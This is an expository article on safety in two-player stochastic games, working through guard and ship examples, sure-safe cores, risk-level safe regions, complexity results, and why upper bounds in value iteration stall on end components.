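# Safe regions in stochastic games with an adversary: bloated end components, bounded value iteration and safety certificates

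## The game between a controller and an adversary

A stochastic game models players who act in rounds in a system that also changes by chance. In the version used for safety questions, there are two players. An adversary tries to bring the system into a set of bad states, called the hazard, and a controller tries to keep it out. Because of chance, the controller often cannot rule out reaching the hazard, but it may still be able to limit the risk. The question is then from which states the controller can keep the probability of ever reaching the hazard below a chosen level, whatever the adversary does.

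Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) describe them as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Computer scientists later used them to analyse open systems, which are programs or machines that must work in surroundings they do not control. In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman model the system and its environment as two players whose simultaneous moves together determine the next state.

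The adversary need not have bad intentions. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a drone that should reach its target safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent regardless of what other aircraft do. The other pilots are presumably not hostile, but a guarantee that holds against hostile pilots also holds against careless ones, and the designer does not need to model how pilots behave.

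### States, moves and chance

The game has finitely many states, and each player has finitely many actions in each state. In every round, the controller and the adversary each pick an action. The current state and the two actions determine a probability distribution over successor states, from which the next state is drawn. The rounds continue forever, and the resulting infinite sequence is called a play. Both players know all the probabilities and see everything that has happened so far, but each picks its action before seeing the other's choice in the current round.

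The controller loses the first time a play enters the hazard, so later moves don't affect the outcome. We can therefore treat the hazard as absorbing, meaning that a play that enters it stays there.

*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) sets out several familiar models as special cases of concurrent games, in which both players may choose an action at the same time. If one player has a single action in every state, the other faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for planning under chance. If neither player has a choice, the game is a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone. In a turn-based game, both players make choices, but never in the same state. When both choose at once, a player can benefit from being unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who expects a fixed move can beat it,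 but has no advantage against a player who picks each of the three moves with equal probability.

### Strategies and the hazard value

A local strategy is a player's probability distribution over its actions in one state. A strategy assigns a local strategy to every possible history. It is memoryless if the local strategy depends only on the current state, and pure if it never randomises. Memoryless strategies are convenient for engineers because a table with one row per state describes them completely. They also simplify the analysis, because once one player fixes a memoryless strategy, the other faces an ordinary MDP.

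Take a strategy α for the adversary and a strategy κ for the controller. Only chance is then left, and play from state s reaches the hazard with a definite probability P(s, α, κ). The hazard value of s is

h(s) = sup_α inf_κ P(s, α, κ).

For each adversary strategy α, the inner term gives the probability that remains after the controller's best reply. The outer term is the supremum of these probabilities over all α, rather than the maximum, because the adversary may be able to get arbitrarily close to a value that no single strategy achieves.

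The order of the two operations does not affect the value, even though the controller here replies to a strategy it already knows. By a theorem that for games of this kind goes back to Everett in 1957, sup inf and inf sup are equal, a property called determinacy. It holds because knowing an opponent's strategy means knowing the probabilities of its actions, but not which action it will draw in the next round.

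The probability of never reaching the hazard is 1 − P(s, α, κ), so the best such probability that the controller can guarantee is sup_κ inf_α (1 − P) = 1 − inf_κ sup_α P. By determinacy, this equals 1 − h(s). An algorithm that approximates h from above therefore approximates the guaranteed safety probability from below.

The risk level λ is the largest acceptable probability of ever reaching the hazard. The safe region at level λ is the set of states s with h(s) ≤ λ. This region grows with λ, and at λ = 0 it is the sure-safe core, the states from which the controller can avoid the hazard in every play.

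### The guard game

A small example, called Hide-Run-or-Slip in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025), shows most of what can happen. A player hides behind cover and wants to run home without being hit by an opponent's only snowball. The version below keeps the rules but renames the actions to suit a safety problem better: hiding becomes lurking, running becomes striking, throwing becomes searching, and waiting becomes holding.

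A guard (the controller) protects a site from an attacker (the adversary). In every round, the attacker lurks or strikes while the guard searches or holds. If the attacker strikes while the guard searches, the guard catches the attacker and the site is safe forever. If the attacker strikes while the guard holds, the hazard occurs, nothing changes, or the guard catches the attacker, each with probability 1/3. If the attacker lurks while the guard searches, the hazard occurs because the guard has left the post. If the attacker lurks while the guard holds, nothing changes and another round begins.

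The game has three states: the start state, the hazard with value 1, and capture with value 0. Here v denotes the hazard value of the start state. The table gives the probability of eventually reaching the hazard after each pair of actions.

| | Guard searches | Guard holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes | 0 | (1 + v)/3 |
| Attacker lurks | 1 | v |

A strike against a holding guard has three equally likely outcomes, with values 1, v and 0, so its entry is their average, (1 + v)/3.

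The value v is 1/2. If the guard always holds, lurking changes nothing, and a strike either leaves the play where it was or ends it, with hazard and capture equally likely. The probability of reaching the hazard is then exactly half the probability that the play ever ends, so it is at most 1/2 however the attacker times the strikes.

Now suppose that in every round the attacker strikes or lurks with probability 1/2 each. If the guard searches, the play ends in capture if the attacker struck and in the hazard if the attacker lurked, so each outcome has probability 1/2. If the guard holds, the round leads to the hazard with probability 1/6, to capture with probability 1/6, and to another round with probability 2/3. Every round therefore ends the play with probability at least 1/3, and when a round ends the play, the hazard and capture are equally likely. It follows that the play ends with probability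 1, and that it ends in the hazard with probability 1/2 whatever the guard does. Together with the previous argument, this gives v = 1/2.

The guard should never search, even though searching is the only action that defeats a strike for certain, because the attacker can exploit any positive probability of searching. If the guard holds until some round and then searches with probability q, the attacker can lurk through that round and toss the coin afterwards. The hazard probability is then q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than 1/2 for every positive q.

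At risk level λ = 0.4, the safe region contains only the capture state. For λ ≥ 0.5, it also contains the start state.

The attacker benefits from the players moving at the same time. If the attacker moved first and in the open, the guard would search after seeing a strike and hold after seeing the attacker lurk, so the hazard would never occur. If the guard moved first, the attacker would lurk against a search and strike against a hold. The guard would therefore hold, and the risk would stay at 1/2, so the guard gains nothing from hiding its own move.

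### One round at a time: the Bellman update

The direct argument for v = 1/2 relied on a symmetry that larger games may not have, so they need a procedure. All the procedures use the same step, called the Bellman update, which starts with an estimate of the hazard value for every state. For a given state, we make a table like the one above, with a row for each adversary action and a column for each controller action. Each cell contains the average estimate of the successor state. This table defines a matrix game, a single-round game in which one player wants a high payoff and the other a low one. A matrix game always has a value and optimal local strategies for both players, which a linear program can find. The Bellman update replaces the state's old estimate with the value of its matrix game.

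In the guard game, the estimate for the start state begins at 0. The matrix row for striking is then 0 if the guard searches and 1/3 if the guard holds, and the row for lurking is 1 and 0. Neither player has an optimal pure choice. The attacker's best strategy is to strike with probability 3/4, which gives an expected value of 1/4 whether the guard searches or holds. The guard's best strategy is to search with probability 1/4, which makes striking and lurking equally good for the attacker. The new estimate is 1/4, the highest probability of the hazard that the attacker can force within one round.

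The guard's optimal local strategy here includes some searching, although in the unlimited game the guard should always hold. A local strategy is optimal for the estimates used to build the table, which may be wrong.

The true hazard value h is a fixed point of the Bellman update, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. With v = 1/2, the table's row for striking reads 0 and 1/2, and the row for lurking reads 1 and 1/2. The guard can limit the attacker to 1/2 by holding, and the attacker can secure that much, so the update returns 1/2. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) restates the classical result that h is the least fixed point. The update can have other fixed points, and each of them overstates the risk in at least one state.

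### Who can attain the value

The controller always has an optimal memoryless strategy. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof, restated here in terms of h. In every state the controller uses a local strategy that solves the matrix game for the true values h. Whatever the adversary does, the expected value of h after the round is then no higher than before it. So if play starts in state s, the expected value of h after any number t of rounds is at most h(s). Since h equals 1 on the hazard, this expectation is at least the probability that play has reached the hazard by round t. That probability is therefore at most h(s) for every t, and so the probability of ever reaching the hazard is also at most h(s).

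The proof needs the controller to have finitely many actions, because otherwise a best local strategy may not exist. Kiefer and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision state and an infinite list of actions, each with about half the risk of the one before. A controller can keep the total risk arbitrarily small by moving down the list over time, but a memoryless controller takes the same risk at every step, so the hazard eventually occurs with probability 1.

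A memoryless strategy can be hard to write down, even with finitely many actions. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) measures a strategy by its patience, which is one divided by the smallest non-zero probability it uses. It constructs a family of games, the Purgatory Duel, in which the safety player needs a patience that is doubly exponential in the size of the game, even to play nearly optimally. In each attempt of the duel, a fair coin decides who tries to escape and who stands guard. The escapee has to guess a hidden number correctly several times in a row; a guess that is too high loses the game, and one that is too low starts a new attempt. Probabilities as small as the safety player needs take exponentially many digits to write out in the ordinary way. This difficulty does not arise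 where all hazard values are 0 or 1, because a pure memoryless strategy is then enough for the controller.

The adversary is in a weaker position, and a variant of the guard game shows why. Change one rule, so that a strike against a holding guard always succeeds. This is the older snowball game, which Kiefer and colleagues work out in full. Let the attacker strike with a small probability ε in every round. If the guard searches with probability x in every round, the probability of the hazard is

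1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)),

and this is never less than 1 − ε. The attacker can make ε as small as it likes, so the hazard value is 1. Yet no strategy attains it. An attacker who never strikes achieves nothing against a guard who always holds. An attacker who does strike has to do so with positive probability in some first round, and a guard who holds until then and searches in that round catches the attacker with positive probability. The limit of ever rarer strikes is no strike at all, which is worthless.

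Grobelna and colleagues carry this conclusion over to the original guard game and write that the attacker there can only come arbitrarily close to 1/2. This is a slip, because the fair coin attains exactly 1/2, as does every fixed striking probability p above 0 and up to 1/2. If the guard searches with probability q in each round, the probability of the hazard is a weighted average of 1/2 and 1 − p, with weights proportional to 2p(1 − q)/3 and q. For these p, neither number is below 1/2. The reasoning from the snowball game fails here because the value there is 1, so any chance of capture keeps the attacker below it, whereas an attacker can attain a value of 1/2 while losing half the time. The slip affects only an illustration, and the value of 1/2 that they state is correct.

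Bordais and colleagues prove a general criterion that settles such cases. A memoryless adversary strategy is optimal if it is optimal in the matrix game for the true values in every state, and if the controller cannot, against it, keep play for ever among states outside the hazard that have positive hazard value. Tossing the coin meets both conditions. Lurking for ever meets the first, since it secures 1/2 in the matrix game at v = 1/2, but fails the second, since a guard who holds can make play go on for ever. Playing optimally in every round's matrix game is enough to make the controller's whole strategy optimal, but it may gain the adversary nothing, because the adversary must eventually reach the hazard.

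Turn-based games have none of these complications. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) cites the theorem that both players in such games have pure memoryless optimal strategies.

Although h exists, it is not easy to compute. Asadi and Chatterjee showed in November 2026 that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as finding the sign of an integer produced by a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Such an integer can have exponentially many digits. The result holds even for the threshold 1/2, with two actions per player and no chance moves. For any tolerance, an approximate value has polynomial-size evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. But nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the value, even in turn-based games.

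### End components and some easily confused terms

An end component is a set of states in which the two players, if they cooperate, can keep play for ever, and within which they can take play from any state to any other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it. To find end components, one can merge the two players into one and treat every pair of actions as a single action. This turns the game into an MDP, for which efficient algorithms exist. In the guard game, the start state by itself is an end component because the attacker can lurk while the guard holds.

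The definition of an end component assumes that the players cooperate, even though they are opponents, because it identifies where play can continue forever. When both players follow memoryless strategies, play settles with probability 1 in some end component and never leaves it. If that component lies outside the hazard, the controller has won. The adversary therefore has to leave such components, but a Bellman update looks only one round ahead, and over one round a move that stays inside seems harmless to the adversary.

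Grobelna and colleagues build their method on this observation. Bounded value iteration is named for the lower and upper bounds on h, which it updates together until they are close. A bloated end component (BEC) is, roughly, an end component in which the adversary's apparently best choices allow play to stay inside, so the upper bound can remain too high.

A "hazardous" strategy, in their usage, is an adversary's choice in a single state that looks best under the current estimates, is strictly better for the adversary than every choice that gives play a chance of leaving the set whatever the controller does, and still lets the controller keep play inside. It is a danger to the calculation and need not involve the hazard. A "trapping" strategy is a locally optimal choice by the controller that keeps play inside the set against every hazardous strategy. With the upper bound at 1 in the guard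 game, lurking is hazardous and holding is trapping, and if both players keep to these choices, play never reaches the hazard.

A BEC counts as safe at level λ once its best exit value, the highest estimate that the adversary can secure by leaving, is at most λ. Not every BEC is safe. For example, the start state of the guard game forms a BEC on its own, and its risk is 1/2.

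## Regions that are safe for certain and regions that are safe up to a given risk

An engineer who accepts no risk needs only the sure-safe core, which is much easier to find than the hazard values. Computing it requires the possible outcomes of each move, but not their probabilities.

### Computing the core

The algorithm works backwards from the hazard and collects the states from which the adversary can force entry with positive probability. In the theory of games on graphs, this collection goes by the name of attractor. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, describe the computation for turn-based games without chance. With chance and simultaneous moves, it runs as follows:

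1. Put all hazard states into a set D.
2. In every state outside D, go through the controller's actions. An action is spoiled if the adversary has some reply after which the next state lies in D with positive probability.
3. Add to D every state in which all the controller's actions are spoiled.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing. The core consists of the states outside D.

Step 2 lets the adversary reply to the controller's action, although in the real game the adversary chooses without seeing it. This does not change the core. Let m be the largest number of adversary actions in any state and p the smallest positive transition probability in the game. An adversary who picks uniformly at random chooses the right reply with probability at least 1/m, so a state that joins D in pass k has a hazard value of at least (p/m)^k. This bound is positive, so no state in D belongs to the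 core.

Every state outside D has at least one unspoiled action. If the controller plays it, the next state also lies outside D, whatever the adversary does and whatever the random outcome. By always playing unspoiled actions, the controller therefore avoids the hazard in every play. Graph-game theorists call the set of states outside D a trap for the adversary, meaning that the adversary cannot leave it as long as the controller plays suitably. This property is stronger than that of the "trapping" strategies in the previous section, which only have to work against hazardous strategies. Grobelna and colleagues compute the same core by starting with all states outside the hazard and keeping, in each pass, only those where some controller action is certain to lead back into the remaining set.

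Hsain and Almuhammadi give the running time as O(|V| + |E|), so it grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of moves. The general version is just as fast if the algorithm keeps a count of the unspoiled actions in each state. When a state joins D, the algorithm goes through the transitions that lead into it, marks the corresponding actions as spoiled and lowers the counts. A state joins when its count reaches zero. The algorithm looks at each possible transition only once, so it can easily handle games with millions of transitions.

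### A ship and a lighthouse

In the following game, the controller is the captain of a ship and the adversary is a saboteur in a lighthouse.

| State | Who chooses | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Captain | Stay in the harbour, or sail to the bay |
| Bay | Captain | Enter the strait, or cut across the reef |
| Strait | Saboteur | Leave the light on: the ship reaches the harbour. Put it out: the ship reaches the harbour or runs onto the reef, with probability 1/2 each |
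| Reef | Nobody | The ship sinks with probability 0.6, and otherwise drifts back to the harbour |
| Wreck | Nobody | This is the hazard, and play stays here |

D starts with only the wreck. In the first pass the reef joins, because a ship there may sink. In the second pass the strait joins, because the saboteur can put out the light. The bay does not join yet, because only cutting across the reef leads into D; the strait was still outside D when this pass began. In the third pass the bay joins, because both of the captain's options there now lead into D. A ship that stays in the harbour is in no danger, so the fourth pass changes nothing and the core is the harbour alone.

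Hsain and Almuhammadi call the states added in the same pass a shell. In a game without chance, a shell's number is the number of moves the adversary needs to force a violation. With chance, it is the length of the shortest unlucky sequence of events that leads to a violation. From the bay, that sequence takes three rounds: strait, reef, wreck.

### Why the core is often too small

The captain can be certain of avoiding a wreck only by staying in port. The algorithm would return the same answer even if a ship on the reef sank with probability one in a billion, because it rules out any action that can fail, however unlikely the failure is. Most useful actions of real machines can fail in some way, so the core of a model that includes these failures tends to be very small.

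The core may be empty, and then the hazard value is 1 in every state. The adversary can choose its actions at random in every round, which gives it at least a fixed positive chance, from any state, of reaching the hazard within as many rounds as the game has states. If it fails, it has that chance again from its new state, so the hazard eventually occurs with probability 1. A guarantee at any level below 1 therefore requires somewhere to stay safe permanently, such as the captured state in the guard game or, for an aircraft, perhaps the state of having landed.

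One way to enlarge the core is to assume that the adversary has fewer moves. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that removing adversary moves never shrinks the controller's winning region. If the saboteur cannot put out the light, the strait and the bay join the harbour in the core, while the reef stays out. The designer has to delete the forbidden moves from the game. If the designer left them in and marked their results as part of the hazard, the adversary could win by making a forbidden move. Wherever the adversary can eventually bring this about, the attractor spreads over the whole state space.

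Membership of the core is also a poor guide to how well a system works while it remains safe. Hsain and Almuhammadi analysed a computer network under attack and four variants of it, and found that the defender could meet the safety requirement in all five. They then had learning agents play attacker and defender within the safe region. On average, 22.7 per cent of computers stayed clean in one variant and 80.7 per cent in another, although the two variants had nearly identical structural measurements.

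### Accepting some risk

If the captain accepts a risk of up to λ, the probabilities begin to matter. The reef has hazard value 0.6, provided that a ship that drifts back to the harbour stays there. In the strait, the saboteur can do no better than put the light out, which gives the strait half that value, 0.3. From the bay, the captain can choose the strait at 0.3 or the reef at 0.6, so the bay also has value 0.3. The safe region therefore contains only the harbour when λ is below 0.3. It gains the bay and the strait at λ = 0.3 and the reef at λ = 0.6.

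At λ = 0.3, the region has a property that the core never has: play can leave it although the captain makes no mistake. From the strait, the ship reaches the reef with probability 1/2, and the reef lies outside the region. The strait belongs to the region because its two outcomes average to

1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.3,

although one of them is twice as dangerous as the accepted level.

When both players use their best local strategies, the hazard value of a state is the probability-weighted average of its successors' hazard values. An average of at most 0.3 can include a value of 0.6 if smaller values balance it. At λ = 0, balancing a positive value would require a negative one, and hazard values are never negative. The core is therefore closed, while the regions for larger λ need not be.

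The guarantee at level λ therefore applies to the risk measured at the start of the run. A captain who entered the strait at a risk of 0.3 and is now on the reef faces a risk of 0.6. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the 0.3 already included the chance of ending up on the reef. But a safety filter that forbids every move that might leave the region would stop the captain from entering the strait, which is the only acceptable route from the bay.

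The opposite rule, which allows every move that stays inside the region, also fails. It lets the captain sail from the harbour to the bay, since the bay has value 0.3. If the ship survives, the rule lets it sail again. Against a saboteur who always puts out the light, each trip sinks the ship with probability 0.3, so three trips sink it with probability 1 − 0.7³, about 66 per cent. The value of 0.3 is the risk if the captain makes one trip and then stays in port. A filter therefore has to track the risk already taken, which the violation budgets in a later section are designed to do.

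### Risk per step and risk per run

The risk of one step is easily confused with the risk of a whole run, as in the case of the ship's repeated trips. Suppose a machine fails with probability 1 per cent in each step, given that it has not failed before. The probability that it fails within n steps is 1 − 0.99^n, which passes one half at the 69th step and is about 63 per cent after 100 steps. This probability tends to 1 as n grows, so a machine that runs forever fails with probability 1. To keep the total risk over 100 steps at 1 per cent, the risk per step would have to be only about 0.01 per cent.

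If every step of an endless run carries the same positive risk of failure, however small, the run eventually fails with probability 1. The total risk can stay below 1 only if the risks per step shrink quickly enough. For example, risks of 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on add up to 2 per cent, and the probability of ever failing is at most this sum. A controller with a memoryless strategy in a finite game cannot produce such a sequence on its own, because it takes the same risk whenever play returns to a state. It can instead bring play to a place where the risk is zero from then on.

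Once both players fix memoryless strategies, each state has a fixed probability of leading to the hazard within a given number of rounds. If play keeps returning to a state where this probability is positive, it reaches the hazard with probability 1, as the ship does if the captain always sails and the saboteur always puts out the light. Except with probability zero, a play that stays safe therefore settles in an end component where these two strategies never lead to the hazard. If the captain always sails through the strait and the saboteur always leaves the light on, the ship circles through harbour, bay and strait for ever. These three states form an end component, but only one of them lies in the core.

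In this last case the ship's safety depends on a choice that the saboteur could change at any time. The same is true of the guard game, where play can stay in the start state for ever although that state lies outside the core. In each of these rounds the attacker could have struck and succeeded with probability 1/3. The total risk to the site is 1/2 rather than certain loss, because a strike may also end in capture, so the attacker cannot keep striking until it succeeds. We therefore learn little about the risk from the time spent in an end component, since the risk depends on what the adversary can achieve when it stops waiting.

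### Two related definitions in control theory

Control engineers have worked with similar regions, mostly without an adversary. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, define the maximal probabilistic safe set. With λ for the tolerance and P(s, κ) for the probability that a controller with strategy κ visits an unsafe state before the run ends, it is

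S*(λ) = { s : inf_κ P(s, κ) ≤ λ }.

This is the safe region at level λ for a game in which the adversary has no choices. The general definition replaces P(s, κ) with its supremum over all adversary strategies.

The main difference is the horizon. Huh and Yang set no fixed number of steps, but they assume that every run reaches a terminal state in finite time. Under this assumption, the Bellman update for a given strategy has a single fixed point, and repeating the update converges to it from any starting estimate. The guard game violates the assumption because the two players can lurk and hold forever.

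The maximal set need not be closed either, and Huh and Yang use this. Their learning agent explores with the riskiest strategy that still meets the tolerance from every state in its current safe set, which is likely to take it outside that set. In their illustration, an agent in a row of five cells steps from a known cell into an unexamined one, returns with high probability, and then adds the new cell to its safe set.

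Another definition, from *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), is based on closure. For a horizon of N steps and a tolerance ε, a set X of permitted states is an (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from every state in X, some strategy keeps play inside X for all N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A play that leaves X counts as a failure even if it avoids the hazard.

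To test a candidate set X, one works backwards from the last step. Let p_N(x) be 1 for states in X and 0 for all others. For each earlier step j, p_j(x) is 0 outside X, and inside X it is the largest expected value of p_{j+1} that any action can achieve. Then p_0(x) is the highest probability of staying in X for N steps when starting from x. To find the maximal invariant set, one starts with all permitted states, removes those where p_0 is below 1 − ε, and repeats the test on the remaining set until no more states are removed.

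The ship example shows how much stricter this is. If the saboteur's choice is fixed so that the light is always out, with N = 3 and ε = 0.3, the first test discards the reef, where the probability of avoiding the wreck is only 0.4. The bay and the strait pass because their probability is exactly 0.7. In the second test the reef no longer counts as permitted, and from the bay or the strait the ship stays inside the remaining set with probability at most 1/2. Both drop out, leaving only the harbour, whereas the safe region at λ = 0.3 had three states.

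In return, the captain can renew the guarantee, because a play that is still in X after N steps is in a state from which the guarantee holds for another N steps. But each renewal adds risk, since the guaranteed survival probabilities multiply, as they do for single steps. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the definition alone guarantees a survival probability of 99 per cent over 100 steps, but only about 37 per cent over 10,000. The hazard value is not limited to a fixed number of steps, so it is more informative for a system that has to work indefinitely.

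### How hard the exact question is

For a given state s and a rational risk level λ, the exact decision problem is whether h(s) ≤ λ. Its difficulty depends mainly on which players can make choices and whether both choose at the same time.

For an MDP, linear programming gives the hazard values h in polynomial time. If only the adversary chooses, the hazard values are the smallest non-negative numbers x(s) such that x = 1 on the hazard and, in every other state, x(s) is at least the average of x over the successors of each action. These conditions are linear, and minimising the sum of all x(s) subject to them gives h. If only the controller chooses, one sets x = 0 on the sure-safe core, requires x(s) to be at most each of these averages, and maximises the sum instead.

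Linear programming has long had polynomial algorithms whose running time also depends on the number of digits in the input. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has now shown that a strongly polynomial algorithm exists. The number of arithmetic operations therefore need not grow with the number of digits in the transition probabilities.

For turn-based games, deciding whether h(s) ≤ λ is in NP ∩ coNP, so either answer has short evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. This evidence is a pure memoryless strategy, written as a table. If h(s) ≤ λ, the evidence is an optimal strategy for the controller. Fixing that strategy leaves the adversary with an MDP, and a linear program confirms that the adversary cannot push the risk above λ. If h(s) > λ, the evidence is a strategy for the adversary, and solving the controller's MDP confirms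 that the controller cannot reduce the risk to λ.

Short evidence can still be hard to find. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues noted in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth* that every deterministic algorithm known at the time needed exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model has since found faster ones. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games among the model's results of October 2026. A quasipolynomial running time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

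In a mean-payoff game, the players compete over a long-run average payoff. A safety game becomes one if the adversary receives 1 for every round in the hazard and 0 for every other round. Since the hazard is absorbing, the average is 1 if play ever reaches it and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of reaching the hazard. Algorithms for stochastic mean-payoff games therefore also solve turn-based safety games. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games with a fixed number of chance positions.

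When both players choose at once, the controller may have to randomise, and the unknown probabilities enter the problem. The condition h(s₀) ≤ λ holds exactly if there are numbers u(s) between 0 and 1, with u = 1 on the hazard and u(s₀) ≤ λ, and a local strategy κ_s for the controller in each state s, such that

Σ_b κ_s(b) Σ_t δ(s, a, b)(t) · u(t) ≤ u(s)

for every state s outside the hazard and every adversary action a. Here b runs over the controller's actions, t over the possible next states, and δ(s, a, b)(t) is the probability of moving to t. The inequality means that the expected value of u never rises, whatever the adversary does. If such numbers exist, the risk from s₀ is at most u(s₀), by the argument in the previous section that showed the controller's memoryless strategy to be optimal. Conversely, if h(s₀) ≤ λ, then h itself and the controller's optimal local strategies satisfy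 all the conditions.

The unknowns κ_s(b) and u(t) are multiplied together, so linear programming no longer applies. The problem is now to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. True statements that such a system has a solution make up the existential theory of the reals. An algorithm can decide whether such a statement is true using polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. But according to Grobelna and colleagues, the algorithms specialised for this problem perform even worse in practice than doubly exponential methods for more general statements about real numbers.

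The theoretical bound has also improved. Fortnow lists a result from the same release that places a broader class of sentences about the real numbers, those with existential quantifiers followed by universal ones, in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE based on counting the solutions of a problem. The result covers the decision problem for concurrent safety games as a special case, but it does not give a practical algorithm.

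### Values that no fraction can express

A small variant of the guard game illustrates a further difficulty with concurrent games. In every round, the attacker and the guard each pick the left or right gate. If they pick different gates, the hazard occurs. If both pick the right gate, the guard catches the attacker. If both pick the left, the guard catches the attacker with probability 1/2, and otherwise they play another round.

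Let v be the hazard value at the start. If the attacker picks the left gate with probability q, the hazard probability is qv/2 + (1 − q) against a guard on the left and q against a guard on the right. The attacker does best by making the two equal. Both are then equal to v, so q = v, and this leads to

v² − 4v + 2 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The value and the attacker's best probability of going left are both irrational, even though every probability in the rules is 0, 1/2 or 1. The value of a turn-based game with rational probabilities is always rational, because fixing both players' optimal tables leaves a Markov chain whose hazard probabilities solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients.

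Bellman updates that start from 0 give the estimates 1/2, 4/7, 7/12 and 24/41 for the two-gate game. The fourth is already correct to three decimal places, but every estimate is a fraction and the value is irrational, so no estimate equals it. An algorithm that works with fractions must therefore stop before reaching the limit and return a bound on its error.

Approximate hazard values are often enough to determine the safe region. Suppose an algorithm has a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the hazard values. A state s is in the safe region if U(s) ≤ λ and outside it if L(s) > λ. Otherwise, it remains undecided until the bounds come closer together. In the two-gate game, bounds of 0.58 and 0.59 are enough to certify safety at λ = 0.6, but not to decide it at λ = 0.586. If h(s) equals λ exactly, the upper bound may approach λ forever without reaching it, a problem an engineer can avoid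 by tolerating a slightly higher λ. The lower bound can only rule states out, so to certify a state as safe, the algorithm needs an upper bound that comes down towards the hazard value.

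## Why an upper bound on the risk can get stuck

Value iteration is the simplest way to approximate the hazard value h. It starts with an estimate for every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman update. To approach h from below, the lower bound L starts at 1 on the hazard and 0 everywhere else. After k updates, L(s) is the highest probability with which the adversary can force the game from s into the hazard within k rounds. Extra rounds can only help the adversary, so L never decreases, and it converges to h.

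The upper bound U on h starts at 0 on the sure-safe core and 1 everywhere else, so U is initially at least h in every state. A Bellman update leaves h unchanged, and raising the estimates of a state's successors never lowers the result of the update, so U never drops below h. Bounded value iteration updates U and the lower bound together.

This works well in the ship example. The table shows the interval from L to U after each update, or a single number where L and U are equal.

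| Updates | Reef | Strait | Bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose the captain accepts a risk of λ = 0.3. After two updates, the bounds certify the strait as safe and the reef as unsafe, but leave the bay undecided. The third update lowers the bay's upper bound to 0.3, which certifies the bay as safe.

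### The guard game from below and from above

Let x be the current estimate for the start state of the guard game. The matrix game has the entries 0 and (1 + x)/3 for striking, and 1 and x for lurking. If x is below 1/2, both players have to mix their actions, and the value of the matrix game is

(1 + x) / (4 − 2x).

Starting from 0, the updates give 0.25, 0.357, 0.413, 0.445 and so on, converging to 1/2. Near the limit, each update removes about a third of the remaining error.

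If x is 1/2 or more, then x is at least (1 + x)/3, so lurking is at least as good for the attacker as striking, whatever the guard does. The guard's best reply to lurking is to hold, which leads back to the start state and its estimate x, so the update leaves the estimate at x.

Every number from 1/2 to 1 is thus a fixed point. The upper bound starts at 1 and stays there, and one that started at 0.8 would stay at 0.8. At λ = 0.6 the start state is safe, since its hazard value is 1/2. But the lower bound never exceeds 0.6 and the upper bound never falls to 0.6, so the state remains undecided however many updates we run.

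In general, updates from below converge to the least fixed point of the Bellman update, which is h, and updates from above converge to the greatest fixed point that is 0 on the core. The quantity 1 − U starts at 1 on the core and 0 elsewhere, and after k updates it is the highest probability with which the controller can force play into the core within k rounds. Updates from above therefore compute the value of a harder problem, in which the controller must reach permanent safety and not just avoid the hazard. In the guard game, the guard cannot force a capture, because an attacker who always lurks is never caught. Updates from above count this endless lurking as a success for the attacker, although it never leads to the hazard.

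### Why end components are to blame

The two problems differ only if play can avoid both the hazard and the core forever. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025) describes a method called maximality inheritance for proving this kind of result. The paper applies it to Markov chains and turn-based games, but the main step also works when the players move at the same time.

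Suppose u is a fixed point that is 1 on the hazard, 0 on the core and larger than h somewhere. Let s be a state where the gap u − h is largest. Suppose the adversary plays a local strategy that is optimal for the estimates u, and the controller plays one that is optimal for the true values h. The expected value of u in the next state is then at least u(s), whatever the controller plays, and the expected value of h is at most h(s), whatever the adversary plays. The expected gap in the next state is therefore at least the gap at s. Since no state has a larger gap than s, the average can be this high only if every possible next state has the same gap.

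The same applies to each of those states, so with these strategies play never leaves the set of states with the largest gap. That set contains no hazard or core states, because their gap is 0. Since the set is finite, play eventually settles in an end component, a part of the set where every state can reach every other.

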